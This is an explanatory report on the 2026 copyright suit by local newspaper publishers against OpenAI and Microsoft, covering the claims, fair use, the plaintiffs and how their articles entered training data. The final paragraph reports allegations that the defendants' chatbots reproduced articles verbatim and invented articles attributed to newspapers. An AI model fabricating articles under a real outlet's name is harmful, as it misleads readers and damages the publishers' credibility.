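# Why small local newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft over AI training

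## The lawsuit and the copyright law behind it

Thirty-five companies, which together run nearly 400 newspapers and news sites in 33 states, filed a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft on 24 June 2026. The case, *Richner Communications, Inc. et al. v. Microsoft Corporation et al.*, is in the federal trial court in Manhattan (the Southern District of New York, case number 26-cv-5320). OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Microsoft has put about $13 billion into OpenAI and sells Copilot, an assistant built on OpenAI's models. The publishers accuse the two companies of copying their articles from the web without permission or payment and using them to train the language models behind both products.

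The lead plaintiff, Richner Communications, publishes the *Long Island Herald* and has about 150 employees. In Richner Communications' *Complaint* (2026), which opened the case, the publishers describe themselves as mostly independent companies, many of them family businesses. Ogden Newspapers has about 1,400 employees and papers in 17 states, while Rye Media Partners, north of New York City, has three employees. Newspapers of New Hampshire, which publishes the *Valley News*, is also a plaintiff.

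One law firm, Platkin LLP, represents all the newspapers. Matthew Platkin was attorney general of New Jersey from 2022 to 2026 and founded the firm in 2026, the year it filed the suit, according to Wildstein's *Nearly 400 local newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft over alleged copyright theft* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks AI copyright cases, reports in *Platkin firm joins the AI copyright lawsuits in representing newspapers* (2026) that three of the four lawyers appearing with him also worked in the New Jersey attorney general's office, and the fourth worked in the antitrust division of the US Justice Department. The lawyers' experience is mostly in public enforcement (consumer protection, antitrust, firearms), not copyright. The site counted this as the 121st copyright suit against AI companies and the firm's first.

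In its press release, which appears in InsiderNJ's *Coalition of hundreds of local and regional newspapers sues OpenAI and Microsoft* (2026), the law firm alleges that "millions" of articles were taken. In the complaint, it alleges "hundreds of thousands". The smaller number is safer because lawyers answer to the court for what they write in a complaint.

### How a language model learns from web text

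Most of the copying in dispute happened before anyone used ChatGPT. It began with crawling, in which software visits a web page, saves a copy, and follows the links to do the same on other pages. The nonprofit Common Crawl lets anyone use its archive of billions of pages, which dates back to 2008. OpenAI has used filtered versions of that archive and also built its own collection, WebText, from pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and voted up.

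Training turns such a collection into a model. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Given the start of a passage, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. Suppose an article reads "the town council voted to close the bridge", and the model, given everything before the last word, assigns "bridge" a probability of 2 percent. The training software then adjusts the parameters very slightly so that the probability of "bridge" would be a little higher next time. It repeats this across an enormous amount of text. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected material or on human ratings of its answers.

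After training, the model consists of parameters rather than a collection of stored articles. It has presumably learned only general patterns of language and fact from most passages. For some passages, though, training adjusts the parameters enough that a suitable prompt can make the model reproduce the text nearly word for word. This is called memorization, and the publishers cite it to argue that a trained model contains retrievable copies of many of the works it learned from.

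ChatGPT and Copilot can also look things up. If a user asks about last night's council meeting, the system can fetch news pages and give them to the model, which uses them to write its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It makes a new copy of the article long after training, so a court could find one kind of copying lawful and the other unlawful.

### What the papers own and what they claim

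A news article is automatically copyrighted as soon as the reporter writes it, and the copyright in a staff reporter's work normally belongs to the employer. The owner has the exclusive right to copy and distribute the article, but this right covers its wording, not the facts it reports. If a town council votes four to one to close a bridge, anyone can report the vote in their own words, and a chatbot can restate it too. This limit is awkward for local newspapers because much of what they sell is facts that nobody else collected.

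The owner of a US work must also register it with the Copyright Office before suing anyone for infringing it. Registration costs money, and many small papers have never done it, which explains why the complaint is rather lopsided.

Only five of the 35 publishers, the ones that list registered works, claim direct infringement: the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, Concord Publishing House, H.S. Gere & Sons, The New Mexican and Newspapers of New Hampshire. They allege that the defendants made infringing copies when they assembled the training collections and when they stored and processed them on Microsoft's supercomputers. They also allege that there are infringing copies in the trained models themselves and in answers that reproduce or adapt articles for users. The same five accuse Microsoft and several companies in OpenAI's corporate structure of vicarious infringement, which makes one party liable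 for another's copying if the first party could have controlled the copying and profited from it.

All 35 publishers bring the remaining claim, which is against OpenAI alone. It concerns copyright management information (CMI), meaning the title, byline, publisher's name, copyright notice and terms of use that accompany an article and show whose it is. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, a plaintiff must show that someone intentionally removed CMI without authority, and knew or had reason to know that doing so would bring about, assist or hide infringement. The publishers allege that OpenAI's text extraction tools kept the body of each article and discarded the rest, including the CMI. This is the only claim open to all the publishers, because most courts have not required copyright registration for claims of this kind.

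Thirty of the publishers, including Richner and Ogden, have no infringement claim, and none of those thirty has any claim against Microsoft. Press accounts tend to blur this difference. Courthouse News' *Newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for mass copyright infringement*, for instance, describes the complaint as "three separate counts of copyright infringement". The thirty publishers' claims could change, because the publishers have reserved the right to add registered works as evidence comes in, and at least one company outside the five, the publisher of the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle*, says it owns some.

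Most of the coalition currently depends on a claim that has divided judges in the same courthouse. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Copyright Suit Consolidation Portends Consistency, Risk* describes how Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed a CMI claim by the news site Raw Story, in conflict with the view of another Manhattan judge, Jed Rakoff. McMahon found that Raw Story lacked standing, which requires a plaintiff in federal court to have suffered a concrete injury. Such an injury is hard to show when a byline is missing from a training copy that no reader sees. Raw Story appealed, and the appeal was pending in October 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Status of all 51 copyright lawsuits v. AI (Oct. 8, 2025)* (2025). In *The New York Times*'s case against the same defendants, the court let every infringement claim go forward in 2025 but dismissed most of the DMCA claims. The Richner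 publishers write that earlier suits like theirs "survived motions to dismiss largely intact", which is a fair description of the infringement claims but too optimistic about the CMI claim that thirty of the publishers rely on.

The publishers ask for a jury trial, damages, the defendants' profits from the copying, and legal fees, without naming a total. They also want a permanent ban on the conduct they complain of and an order that the defendants remove all copies of the registered works from their training collections and models. Files in a collection are easy to delete, but a trained model has no separate file for each article, so full compliance might mean training a new one.

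### Fair use and the defendants' replies

The main defense is fair use, the rule in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. It works case by case. A judge weighs four factors, which Congress wrote into section 107 of the Copyright Act:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Copying for a new purpose, which lawyers call "transformative", counts in the copier's favor, and commercial use tends to count against.
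2. The nature of the work. Factual writing gets weaker protection than fiction, which hurts newspapers somewhat.
3. The amount copied. In training, this is generally the whole article.
4. The effect on the market for the work, including whether the new product replaces the original and whether the owner loses license fees.

Courts have no formula for weighing the fair use factors. *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, reduces the dispute to whether AI models serve a different purpose from the works they learned from or substitute for them. The first three judges to rule on AI training split two to one in favor of fair use.

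Fair use is technically a defense to infringement, not to the removal of copyright management information (CMI). But it would probably still weaken the claims of the thirty unregistered publishers. They have to show that OpenAI had reason to know the missing bylines would help or hide infringement, and if the copying was lawful, there may have been no infringement to help or hide.

Neither company had a comment for Courthouse News the day after the filing. In their first replies to the suit, OpenAI cited fair use and said it trains on publicly available data, and Microsoft said the claims lacked merit. An article that anyone can read for free is still under copyright, so public availability matters mainly as part of a fair use argument. The publishers also dispute that the data was all publicly available, alleging that the defendants' crawlers took pages from behind paywalls.

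Both companies have argued fair use in the older cases. In September 2026 Microsoft asked the Manhattan court for judgment in its favor, arguing that training on books and news is fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. OpenAI had earlier dropped some other defenses from its answers to the news plaintiffs, including that it reasonably believed its copying was fair use, but it kept the fair use defense itself, according to the law firm McKool Smith. On 30 October OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs by outside parties supporting it and accused the *Times* of seeking "an undeserved payday". The central argument for fair use, as one of those briefs puts it, is that a developer copies articles to analyze them, not to give people copies to read.

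Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, points out that OpenAI's selection includes nothing from supporters of the news organizations. It also leaves out a brief that the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, had offered the day before in support of neither side. Wikimedia argues that training was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not. If a court agreed, the Richner publishers could lose on training and still have claims over those answers, though this would mainly help the five with registrations.

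### The larger case next door

When similar federal suits are pending in different districts, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation can send them all to one judge for pretrial proceedings. OpenAI asked for this when it faced twelve copyright suits in California and New York. The panel's *Transfer Order* records that OpenAI wanted the cases in northern California and that Microsoft was content with either place. The panel sent the cases to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, and the combined litigation, No. 1:25-md-03143, now includes the suits by the *Times*, the *Daily News* and the Authors Guild.

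The Richner publishers present their case as a continuation of these earlier lawsuits. They write that others have already brought "these same claims against these same Defendants", and they filed in the same courthouse. The panel therefore does not need to act, because the Manhattan court can assign the case to Stein as a related one.

It is unclear whether it has done so. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) listed the case on its map of AI litigation without a judge's name, although most of the cases around it had one. No transfer, stay or answer from the defendants seems to have been reported by early December, though the docket may contain one that nobody wrote about. A pause would be unsurprising, since McKool Smith reported that the court had put several proceedings on hold until it decides the fair use motions, and that OpenAI wanted the same for a suit by the publisher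 Ziff Davis.

Those motions seek summary judgment, a decision without a trial on the ground that the important facts are not in dispute. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reported that the news organizations filed their opposition in October. The Justice Department has supported the defendants. The last briefs were due on 6 November, and the court had not scheduled a hearing when it set that deadline, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). At the start of November, the plaintiffs, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling.

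A decision by Stein would not formally bind the Richner publishers, who are not parties to the motions, but its effects would be hard to avoid in practice. If their case is assigned to him, he is unlikely to reach a different conclusion about the same training. If it is assigned to another judge, a Second Circuit ruling on appeal would bind both judges.

### The second group of publishers

On 16 September 2026, Platkin LLP filed a complaint in the same court for 26 more publishers. One of them is the Boston Institute for Nonprofit Journalism, whose director announced the news two days later in *Editor's Note* (Pramas, 2026). Pramas put the combined total at 60 publishers with more than 500 outlets, and linked to an InsiderNJ article with a headline about the suit growing to more than 550 publications. His total of 60 implies 34 publishers in the June group, but the June complaint lists 35,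 so the total should be 61 unless one has since dropped out.

It is unclear whether this was a new lawsuit or an amended version of the first. Pramas writes of "joining an existing legal action", which suggests an amendment, but also of a complaint on behalf of "our group of 26". An amended complaint would ordinarily restate the claims of all the plaintiffs, old and new, so it seems slightly more likely that this is a second suit that the lawyers intend to run alongside the first. The difference matters somewhat because copyright claims have a three-year time limit, which for a new suit is measured from its own filing date.

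Pramas also calls the case a class action. In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and if a judge approves the class, its members can share in the result without having filed anything. The June complaint contains no class allegations. It lists each publisher by name, and the publishers seek relief only for themselves. The September complaint could differ, but Pramas describes his organization joining by name, which class members do not have to do, so he probably means only that many publishers are suing together. Under the June complaint, at least, a small paper that did not join has no share in whatever the others win.

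## The Valley News and the other small-town plaintiffs

Newspapers of New England owns the *Valley News*, a daily paper for towns on both sides of the New Hampshire–Vermont border. The company and the subsidiary that publishes the paper were both listed as plaintiffs in the complaint that Richner Communications and other publishers filed on 24 June 2026. On 1 July, the *Valley News* reported that its owner "has joined" the lawsuit, which could suggest that other publishers had sued first. David Brooks of the *Concord Monitor*, which has the same owner, wrote the article. Some sister papers carried the news even later. The *Monadnock Ledger-Transcript* published nearly the same text on 6 July as *Monitor joins suit against OpenAI, Microsoft for content theft in AI training* (Brooks, 2026), and the *Daily Hampshire Gazette* followed on 9 July with *Gazette parent company joins suit against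 copying of material for training AI* (Merzbach, 2026).

Newspapers of New England is a family business with papers in three states and a 138-year history, according to *Newspapers of New England names Palmer as CEO* (Merzbach, 2026). Besides the *Valley News*, it owns the *Concord Monitor* and the *Monadnock Ledger-Transcript* in New Hampshire, and the *Daily Hampshire Gazette*, which dates to 1786, the *Greenfield Recorder* and the *Athol Daily News* in Massachusetts. Its three publishing subsidiaries have about 175 employees and a paid circulation of about 31,000, according to the complaint. Chuck Goodrich, who remains on the board, was chief executive when the company sued. Shawn Palmer, who had run the Massachusetts papers, succeeded him on 5 July, eleven days after the filing.

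The company has an unusually strong position in the case because it owns two of the five plaintiffs with infringement claims: Newspapers of New Hampshire, which publishes the *Valley News*, and H.S. Gere & Sons, which publishes the *Gazette*. Its third subsidiary, which publishes the Greenfield and Athol papers, lists no copyright registrations and has only the claim about removed copyright information. The main text of the complaint does not divide Newspapers of New Hampshire's registrations among its three papers.

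### A six-day paper for 46 towns

The *Valley News*, which began publishing in 1952, covers the Upper Valley, a region along the Connecticut River. Its reporters go to selectboard meetings, school board hearings, courtrooms and high school games. The paper has 5,593 daily print readers and 2,387 digital subscribers, according to its *2025 Report to Readers* (2025). It says it covers 46 communities in its appeal to donors but 44 in its pitch to advertisers; the complaint also gives 46. It prints six days a week, and a weekday copy costs $2.

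The staff page in the same report lists 24 people, including the publisher, Rich Wallace. Three sell advertising, two are interns, and two veteran journalists, Jim Kenyon and John Lippman, retired during the year. Some of the rest take photographs, edit or write columns, so the paper probably has fewer than ten reporters for its 46 towns.

News coverage in the region is thin. Manchester Ink Link's *When the lights go out* describes Sullivan County, New Hampshire, where the *Valley News* is one of the few remaining news sources. The paper covers the county's big stories, such as its recent school funding troubles, and its more successful high school teams. But Colin Sanborn, a librarian in Claremont, said the remaining papers can't offer the county what a hometown newspaper did.

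The *Valley News* reaches many more people online than in print, but most of them read little. It reports 350,000 visitors and 600,000 page views a month, or fewer than two pages per visitor. Subscribers get "unlimited access", which implies some limit for everyone else, but casual readers can evidently still get in. Digital subscribers amount to less than 1 percent of monthly visitors. Many of the others presumably follow a link from a search engine or social media, read one story and leave. A chatbot could replace those visits fairly easily. The morning headlines email, which goes to 14,287 people and is introduced each day by a member of the newsroom, would be harder to replace.

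The Valley News has been cutting back for years, and the reasons it has given have little to do with AI. Vermont Public's *The 'Valley News' Is Cutting Jobs* (2018) reported that the paper cut three jobs in advertising design, moved its printing from West Lebanon to Concord and narrowed its pages, partly because of a tariff on newsprint. This was four years before ChatGPT was released. At the end of 2023, when it was one of the last papers in New England to print seven days a week, it dropped its Sunday edition. In its note to readers, the Valley News (2023) pointed mainly to wider changes in local journalism and said that financial pressure had pushed most of its peers to cut print days long before. In 2025 it moved much of its delivery to the Postal Service because it struggled to find and keep drivers.

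Wallace's letter to readers at the end of 2025 is fairly optimistic. It describes a new website, an app and plans for more video and arts coverage. Wallace does not mention AI companies, and comes closest when saying that the staff-written newsletter offers context readers "won't find in an automated digest".

But subscriptions and advertising no longer pay for the whole newsroom. The paper used to take part in Report for America, a program that places journalists in local newsrooms and helps pay them. When that partnership ended, the paper set up its own version, in which two lead donors and several smaller ones fund two full-time staff writers a year. The staff page lists six staff writers besides Lippman, including interns, so donations may be paying for about a third of them. The Valley News warns that keeping both positions will take "ongoing commitment from readers".

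### What the paper has said about its stake

The *Valley News* has said very little about why it is suing. In his report for the paper, Brooks mostly restates the complaint. He quotes nobody from the paper or its parent company and gives no figures for lost readers, advertising or subscriptions. His most striking line, that unchecked AI companies will be "a death knell for local journalism", is a quotation from the 35 publishers' joint complaint. He adds that Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster have also sued OpenAI.

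Anything more specific about the paper's stake is inference, though some of it is fairly safe. Richner Communications and its fellow plaintiffs say that they depend on some mix of advertising, subscriptions and content licensing, and that the defendants have deprived them of revenue from all three. They allege that chatbots divert readers from their sites, which reduces advertising and subscription revenue, and that OpenAI and Microsoft should have paid to license their articles. The *Valley News* sells advertising and subscriptions. It also asks for donations on its website, and people don't see that request if they get the result of a school board vote from ChatGPT instead. It is unclear whether the paper has ever earned much from licensing.

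In December 2025 the Valley News told advertisers, "Our digital audience continues to grow". Six months later its publisher joined in alleging that the defendants had diverted traffic from the plaintiffs' sites and so reduced their revenue. The two statements fit badly together, but both could be true. The first is sales copy, with no earlier figures to compare it with, and the audience might have grown faster without ChatGPT. The paper could also have gained visitors while other plaintiffs lost them. But the defendants' lawyers would surely quote the sentence if the paper claimed to have lost readers, which matters because the effect on the market is one of the four fair use factors. The paper's case looks stronger on license fees, because that argument doesn't depend on a drop in traffic.

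### How small and how local the plaintiffs are

In the complaint, the publishers call themselves "generally independently-owned newspaper companies" and say that many are "family-owned small businesses". Their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, made a stronger but less accurate claim in an interview with Brier Dudley, who edits the Free Press Initiative, a *Seattle Times* project on the newspaper industry's troubles. Platkin called them "largely mom-and-pop operations" and "family owned for the most part" (Dudley, 2026, *Local newspapers’ AI lawsuit is a righteous battle*).

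The 35 plaintiffs represent about 24 separate owners, or fewer if some have ties that the complaint doesn't mention. Newspapers of New England accounts for four plaintiffs, counting the parent company, AIM Media for three, and WEHCO Newspapers and Straus for two each. Another five, three of which have "Rust Publishing" in their names, are based in Cape Girardeau, Missouri, and probably share an owner. In a press release carried by InsiderNJ, Platkin's firm called the group "the largest coalition of local newspaper publishers ever assembled". That may well be true, but its size comes more from the number of papers than the number of owners.

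The owners also vary enormously in size. These figures are from the complaint:

| Owner | What it publishes | Employees | Circulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rye Media Partners | *The Rye Record* | 3 | 10,500 |
| AmNews Corp. | *The New York Amsterdam News* | 18 full-time, plus 46 regular freelancers | 106,000 a month, print and digital |
| Richner Communications | *Long Island Herald* (24 editions), *The Riverdale Press* and others | 150 | Not given |
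| Newspapers of New England | Six newspapers and some smaller titles | 175 | 31,100 paid |
| CherryRoad Media | About 102 outlets in 19 states | 300 | 60,000 |
| WEHCO Newspapers | *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette* and other papers in and around Arkansas | 602 | 67,609 paid subscribers |
| Ogden Newspapers | Papers in 17 states | 1,400 | 300,000 print |

The circulation figures are only roughly comparable, since some count paying subscribers and others probably include free copies, so the staff figures are more useful. The plaintiffs employ between 4,200 and 4,500 people in total, depending on whether WEHCO's 602 already includes the 265 at the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette*. Ogden employs about a third of them, and Ogden, WEHCO, AIM and CherryRoad together employ more than 60 percent. Nine of the 24 owners have fewer than 50 employees each and about 200 combined, less than 5 percent of the total.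 "Mom-and-pop" is a reasonable description of those nine but a loose one for most of the others.

Family ownership doesn't settle the matter either, because a family can own a large chain. One family has owned Ogden since 1890, and Ogden is the largest employer in the case. It is also the only company that the complaint's individual profiles describe as family-owned. Other sources describe Richner Communications and Newspapers of New England the same way, and the names of Shaw Family Holdings and Straus Newspapers suggest that they are family-owned too. Platkin may therefore be right that most of the plaintiffs are family businesses, but the complaint doesn't contain enough information to check. His statement to Dudley that they are "not large hedge-fund operations" is better supported. In that respect they differ from the dailies that sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, which belong to the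 hedge fund Alden Global Capital.

CherryRoad Media owns many very small newspapers, including about a quarter of the outlets in the suit. Jeremy Gulban, a technology entrepreneur in New Jersey, began buying newspapers in 2020. On average, each has a circulation of under 600 and about three employees. To readers in those towns, the papers are still small and local, even if the owner is several states away. Some of the publishers' evidence comes from a 2019 snapshot of the web, taken before Gulban bought his first paper, so CherryRoad's right to sue over copying from that period may depend on whether the sellers transferred their legal claims along with the papers.

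Richner Communications is a more straightforward case, a family company on Long Island whose *Herald* has 24 editions serving about 80 communities. It is small next to *Newsday*, the island's main daily, which separately sued the same defendants in September (D'Auria, 2026, *Newsday sues OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright infringement*). But Richner has 150 employees, which is a lot for a publisher of community weeklies and fifty times the staff of *The Rye Record*.

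The *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette* is the hardest of the plaintiffs' papers to call small. It covers a whole state, has more than 700,000 monthly online users, and has repeatedly won its state press association's top award for larger dailies. "Regional" describes it better than "local", and the publishers use both words in the complaint. It is also one of the five plaintiffs with registered works to sue over. No plaintiff with fewer than 35 employees lists any, so the companies that best fit Platkin's description tend to have weaker claims.

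*The New York Amsterdam News* has a small staff and has covered New York City since 1909, with a particular focus on the city's Black and Brown residents. It serves a community that larger papers have often neglected, which seems as good a reason to call it local as distance from a city. Straus has seven employees putting out neighborhood papers in Manhattan, including *Our Town* and *The West Side Spirit*. In the complaint, the publishers describe local news as coverage of everyday civic life that national outlets do not provide, and all of these papers fit that description.

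The Boston Institute for Nonprofit Journalism, one of the publishers in the September filing, asks for tax-deductible donations, trains new reporters and shares its articles free with other community outlets in Massachusetts. It still chooses who may use its stories and how, although OpenAI could argue that copying them cost the institute nothing because it gives them away. Pramas, the institute's director, objects that the companies took its articles without permission as well as without payment.

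Nearly all the plaintiffs publish local news. Most of the papers are small, but fewer than half of the owners are. An owner's size has little bearing on the law, since none of the four fair use factors concerns the size of the company suing. It matters more for public sympathy, and for judging what the money would do if the publishers won. A payment to Rye Media Partners could presumably change what a three-person newsroom can cover, whereas a payment to a chain with papers in 17 states might not reach any particular newsroom.

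### What the publishers say they want

Dudley interviewed two executives for his column, and their comments are the fullest public account of the plaintiffs' motives. Zack Richner, of the lead plaintiff, said that publishers were "not anti-innovation or anti-progress" and that AI tools might help journalists do their jobs. He objected that the tools "were built on the backs of our workers" and that other people were enjoying the results. "We just want it to be shared fairly," he said. He also wants payment for his company's work "regardless of the channel", which could cover chatbot answers as well as training.

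Gulban talked more about control. In his view, newspapers spent heavily to build websites that could earn money from advertising and subscriptions, and now AI companies may profit instead, from articles they didn't write. He wasn't in the business in the early years of the web, but he often hears publishers say they can't repeat a time when "we gave away the content and hoped for the best". This time, he said, they feel they need to be "more in control of our own destiny".

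Brian Zayatz of *The Shoestring*, a small outlet in western Massachusetts that sued with the September group, blames technology companies more than publishers for that history. Zayatz (2026) writes in *The Shoestring, other news publishers sue OpenAI and Microsoft* that readers had become used to finding local news through Google and Facebook. In the mid-2010s, by this account, those companies kept the audience for themselves by promoting sponsored and addictive content instead. Zayatz calls AI companies "only the latest players" in this history and says they "stole from us". The article describes the September filing as a separate suit that follows the June one.

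The comparison with search and social media helps explain why publishers would sue before they can measure their losses, but it is not exact. Most papers let Google index their pages because they wanted the visitors it sent. They got nothing, not even a link, in return for the articles in a training collection. Gulban's remark about giving content away therefore fits the earlier period better, since the publishers say nobody asked them this time.

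All these statements come from people with a stake in the lawsuit, and Dudley openly supports them. Richner's remark about his workers also resembles the complaint, in which Richner Communications and the other publishers write that the defendants built their businesses "on the backs of the Publishers". Neither Richner nor Gulban gave a figure for lost readers or revenue in Dudley's column. Their reasons are mainly about fairness and control of the articles, and would still apply if traffic to their sites had not fallen.

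The two men want more than their companies can currently sue for. Richner Communications and CherryRoad are among the thirty publishers without an infringement claim, so for now they could win money only over the missing bylines and copyright notices, not over the copying. The publisher of the *Valley News* has an infringement claim, but it has said far less in public about what it hopes to get.

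Pramas told his readers there was "doubtless a long road ahead" before any chance of compensation, but he called the addition of new plaintiffs exciting and said he and the other publishers were looking forward to the journey.

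## What the newspapers say was taken from them

OpenAI has never published a list of the articles it trained on, so the publishers have had to work out what it took. OpenAI described its early datasets in some detail, disclosed much less about GPT-3's in 2020, and declined in its 2023 report on GPT-4 to explain how it had built that model's dataset. Richner Communications and the other publishers rely on the early descriptions, on public datasets that resemble OpenAI's, and on tests that larger news organizations ran for their own lawsuits.

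Many of their allegations therefore use the phrase "upon information and belief", which lawyers use when a plaintiff has reason to think something is true but cannot yet prove it. This is normal at the start of a case. If the defendants ask a judge to dismiss the complaint, the judge generally assumes that its factual allegations are true, and the plaintiffs can demand the defendants' records later.

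### The path of one article

In the complaint, Richner Communications, which owns the *Long Island Herald*, uses a *Herald* story headlined "Valley Stream North seniors learn life lessons" to show what copyright management information (CMI) looks like. On the *Herald*'s website, the story has a title and a byline, and the page carries a copyright notice and terms of use. The publishers do not claim in the complaint's main text that this story reached OpenAI, but it can illustrate the process they allege.

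The first step is crawling, and the Valley Stream story could have reached OpenAI by either of two routes. It would have entered WebText, the dataset behind GPT-2, only if someone had posted a link to it on Reddit that received at least three "karma", the forum's measure of approval. It could also have come through Common Crawl, a nonprofit's web archive that is far less selective and had the largest weight in GPT-3's training. In that case, the nonprofit's crawler copied the story from the *Herald*'s site, and OpenAI then copied it from the archive.

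The publishers accuse the defendants of crawling their websites "secretly", but their figures for Common Crawl cover pages that a third party collected openly. This may not matter much in law, because the publishers also object to copying from other people's datasets, and downloading an article from an archive still makes a new copy.

The publishers also allege that the crawling reached articles behind paywalls, but they don't give an example or explain how. This is technically plausible because some newspaper sites send the whole article to the reader's browser and then cover it with a subscription notice, so a crawler that ignores the notice can read the full text. The publishers also point to a feature for "avoiding IP blocks" in Newspaper, one of the programs OpenAI used. But IP blocks shut out particular internet addresses, not readers who haven't paid, and the feature's existence doesn't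 prove that OpenAI used it.

The publishers bring no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's provision against bypassing access controls. In the case brought by Ziff Davis, Judge Sidney Stein ruled in December 2025 that a crawler does not violate this provision by ignoring a robots.txt file, in which a site's owner asks crawlers to stay away (Sookman, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*). Paywalls are a separate issue, and Stein's *Opinion and Order* (2025) notes that Ziff Davis does not typically use them.

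Once OpenAI had a web page, it needed to separate the article from the menus, advertisements and links to other stories, which are of little use for training. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-2 paper that it extracted the text using two publicly available programs together, Dragnet and Newspaper. Dragnet's creators described its purpose as separating the main content from navigation, advertising, "copyright notices and the like". Newspaper can also return the author and title if the user requests them. The publishers infer that OpenAI did not request them, because Dragnet generally left them out and OpenAI wanted consistent data.

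After this step the Valley Stream story would be plain text, without the headline, the names of the reporter and newspaper, or the copyright notice, unless one of these appeared in the body. The publishers believe that OpenAI saved the extracted text as a backup. OpenAI and Microsoft then allegedly ran the text through the model repeatedly on Microsoft's supercomputers. A ChatGPT user might later receive a passage from the story, either because the model had memorized it or because the search function had just fetched the page.

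The extraction step is well documented for GPT-2 but not for later models. The publishers allege that OpenAI has used the same or similar methods ever since, mainly on the grounds that it has never announced a change. This is weak evidence because OpenAI had largely stopped describing its methods.

### What the public datasets contain

A technology consultant working for the publishers' lawyers looked for the publishers' websites in two public datasets, OpenWebText and C4, neither of which is the dataset that OpenAI used. OpenWebText is an attempt by outside researchers to recreate WebText. C4 is a filtered, English-language part of a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, and Google researchers made it to train their own models.

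The consultant found text from 21 of the 35 plaintiffs in OpenWebText, about 3.4 million tokens, and from 33 in C4. Richner Communications and the other publishers put the C4 total at "more than 115 million" tokens, although the figures they list add up to about 129 million. The two plaintiffs missing from C4 are Casa Grande Valley Newspapers, which appears in OpenWebText, and Newspapers of New England, which publishes through subsidiaries that have their own entries.

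These are some of the figures, with a rough estimate of the number of articles in C4:

| Publisher | Tokens in OpenWebText | Tokens in C4 | Approximate articles in C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ogden Newspapers | None listed | 71,039,148 | 133,000 |
| CherryRoad Media | 550,205 | 15,854,582 | 30,000 |
| Richner Communications | None listed | 2,963,190 | 5,600 |
| Newspapers of New Hampshire | 142,467 | 2,346,200 | 4,400 |
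| H.S. Gere & Sons | 106,853 | 1,207,887 | 2,300 |
| Rust Publishing NE | 484 | 677,230 | 1,300 |
| Rye Media Partners | None listed | 118,855 | 220 |
| AIM Media Indiana | 891,256 | 1,487 | 3 |
| The New Mexican | 14,848 | 334 | Less than 1 |

Rust Publishing NE is the easiest entry to interpret, because the company publishes only one newspaper, the *McCook Gazette* in southwestern Nebraska. The *Gazette* has 23 employees and a circulation of about 2,564. A token of English text is about three-quarters of a word on average, and 400 words is a reasonable guess for the length of a local news story. The calculation then goes:

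- 677,230 tokens × 0.75 = about 508,000 words
- 508,000 words ÷ 400 = about 1,270 articles

The text would amount to about 2,000 articles if the average story had 250 words, or about 850 if it had 600. Some of the text is probably not news stories, since newspaper sites also carry obituaries, event listings and notices.

For the *Gazette*'s share of the dataset, the total size of C4 is also needed. Dodge and colleagues, whose 2021 study of C4 the publishers cite, counted about 156 billion tokens. They may have counted tokens differently from the consultant, so the result is only approximate:

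- 677,230 ÷ 156,000,000,000 = about 0.0004 percent

Text from the *McCook Gazette* makes up one in every 230,000 tokens in C4, equivalent to about one page in every 575 books of 400 pages each.

By the same arithmetic, Newspapers of New Hampshire accounts for about 4,400 articles and 0.0015 percent of C4. The main text of the complaint does not divide the figure between the *Valley News* and the company's other papers. All the plaintiffs together account for about 240,000 articles and 0.08 percent. That total fits the complaint's "hundreds of thousands" of articles much better than the "millions" in the law firm's press release, although C4 comes from a single snapshot and OpenAI may have copied more.

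More than half of the plaintiffs' tokens in C4 come from Ogden, the largest company in the suit. The five publishers with infringement claims account for only about 6 percent, and some of that text may come from articles they never registered. One of the five, The New Mexican, has 334 tokens in C4, less than a typical article. It has better evidence in OpenWebText, which contains enough of its text for perhaps 28 articles.

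The counts probably also include some text that the plaintiffs don't own. Many local dailies print stories from the Associated Press and other wire services, and a count of everything on a newspaper's website would include those stories.

A reconstructed dataset can differ greatly from the original, just as these two differ from each other. AIM Media Indiana has more text than any other plaintiff in OpenWebText and almost none in C4. The *McCook Gazette* has the equivalent of about one short article in OpenWebText, and Ogden isn't listed there. These gaps are likely because one dataset depends on what people posted to Reddit and the other on a broad crawl, but they make it risky to conclude much about a small paper from either one. OpenAI did its own filtering of Common Crawl, which could easily have removed a few articles but is much less likely to have removed all of Ogden's 71 million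 tokens in C4.

The publishers are appropriately careful about GPT-3, writing that their articles "likely appeared" in its Common Crawl data. They have the same kind of evidence for GPT-2, but they state as a fact that its WebText dataset includes works owned by many of them. The *Seattle Times* reasoned similarly when it sued the same defendants in September 2026, alleging that they put its articles into training datasets, "consistent with the methods" that other publishers had accused them of using.

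If the case gets far enough, the publishers can ask to search OpenAI's actual training data for their web addresses. That search could settle most of this, and the reconstructions would no longer matter much.

### Whether ChatGPT has repeated their articles

The main text of the complaint includes no ChatGPT or Copilot answer that copies a plaintiff's article. Richner Communications and the other publishers rely instead on tests by *The New York Times*, the *Daily News*, Ziff Davis and others that sued earlier. They write that in some of those tests, a model produced hundreds of words from one article in a single response. TechCentral reported in 2024 that the newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital had also alleged that the defendants' systems reproduced their articles "verbatim", and that the systems invented articles and attributed them to the papers.

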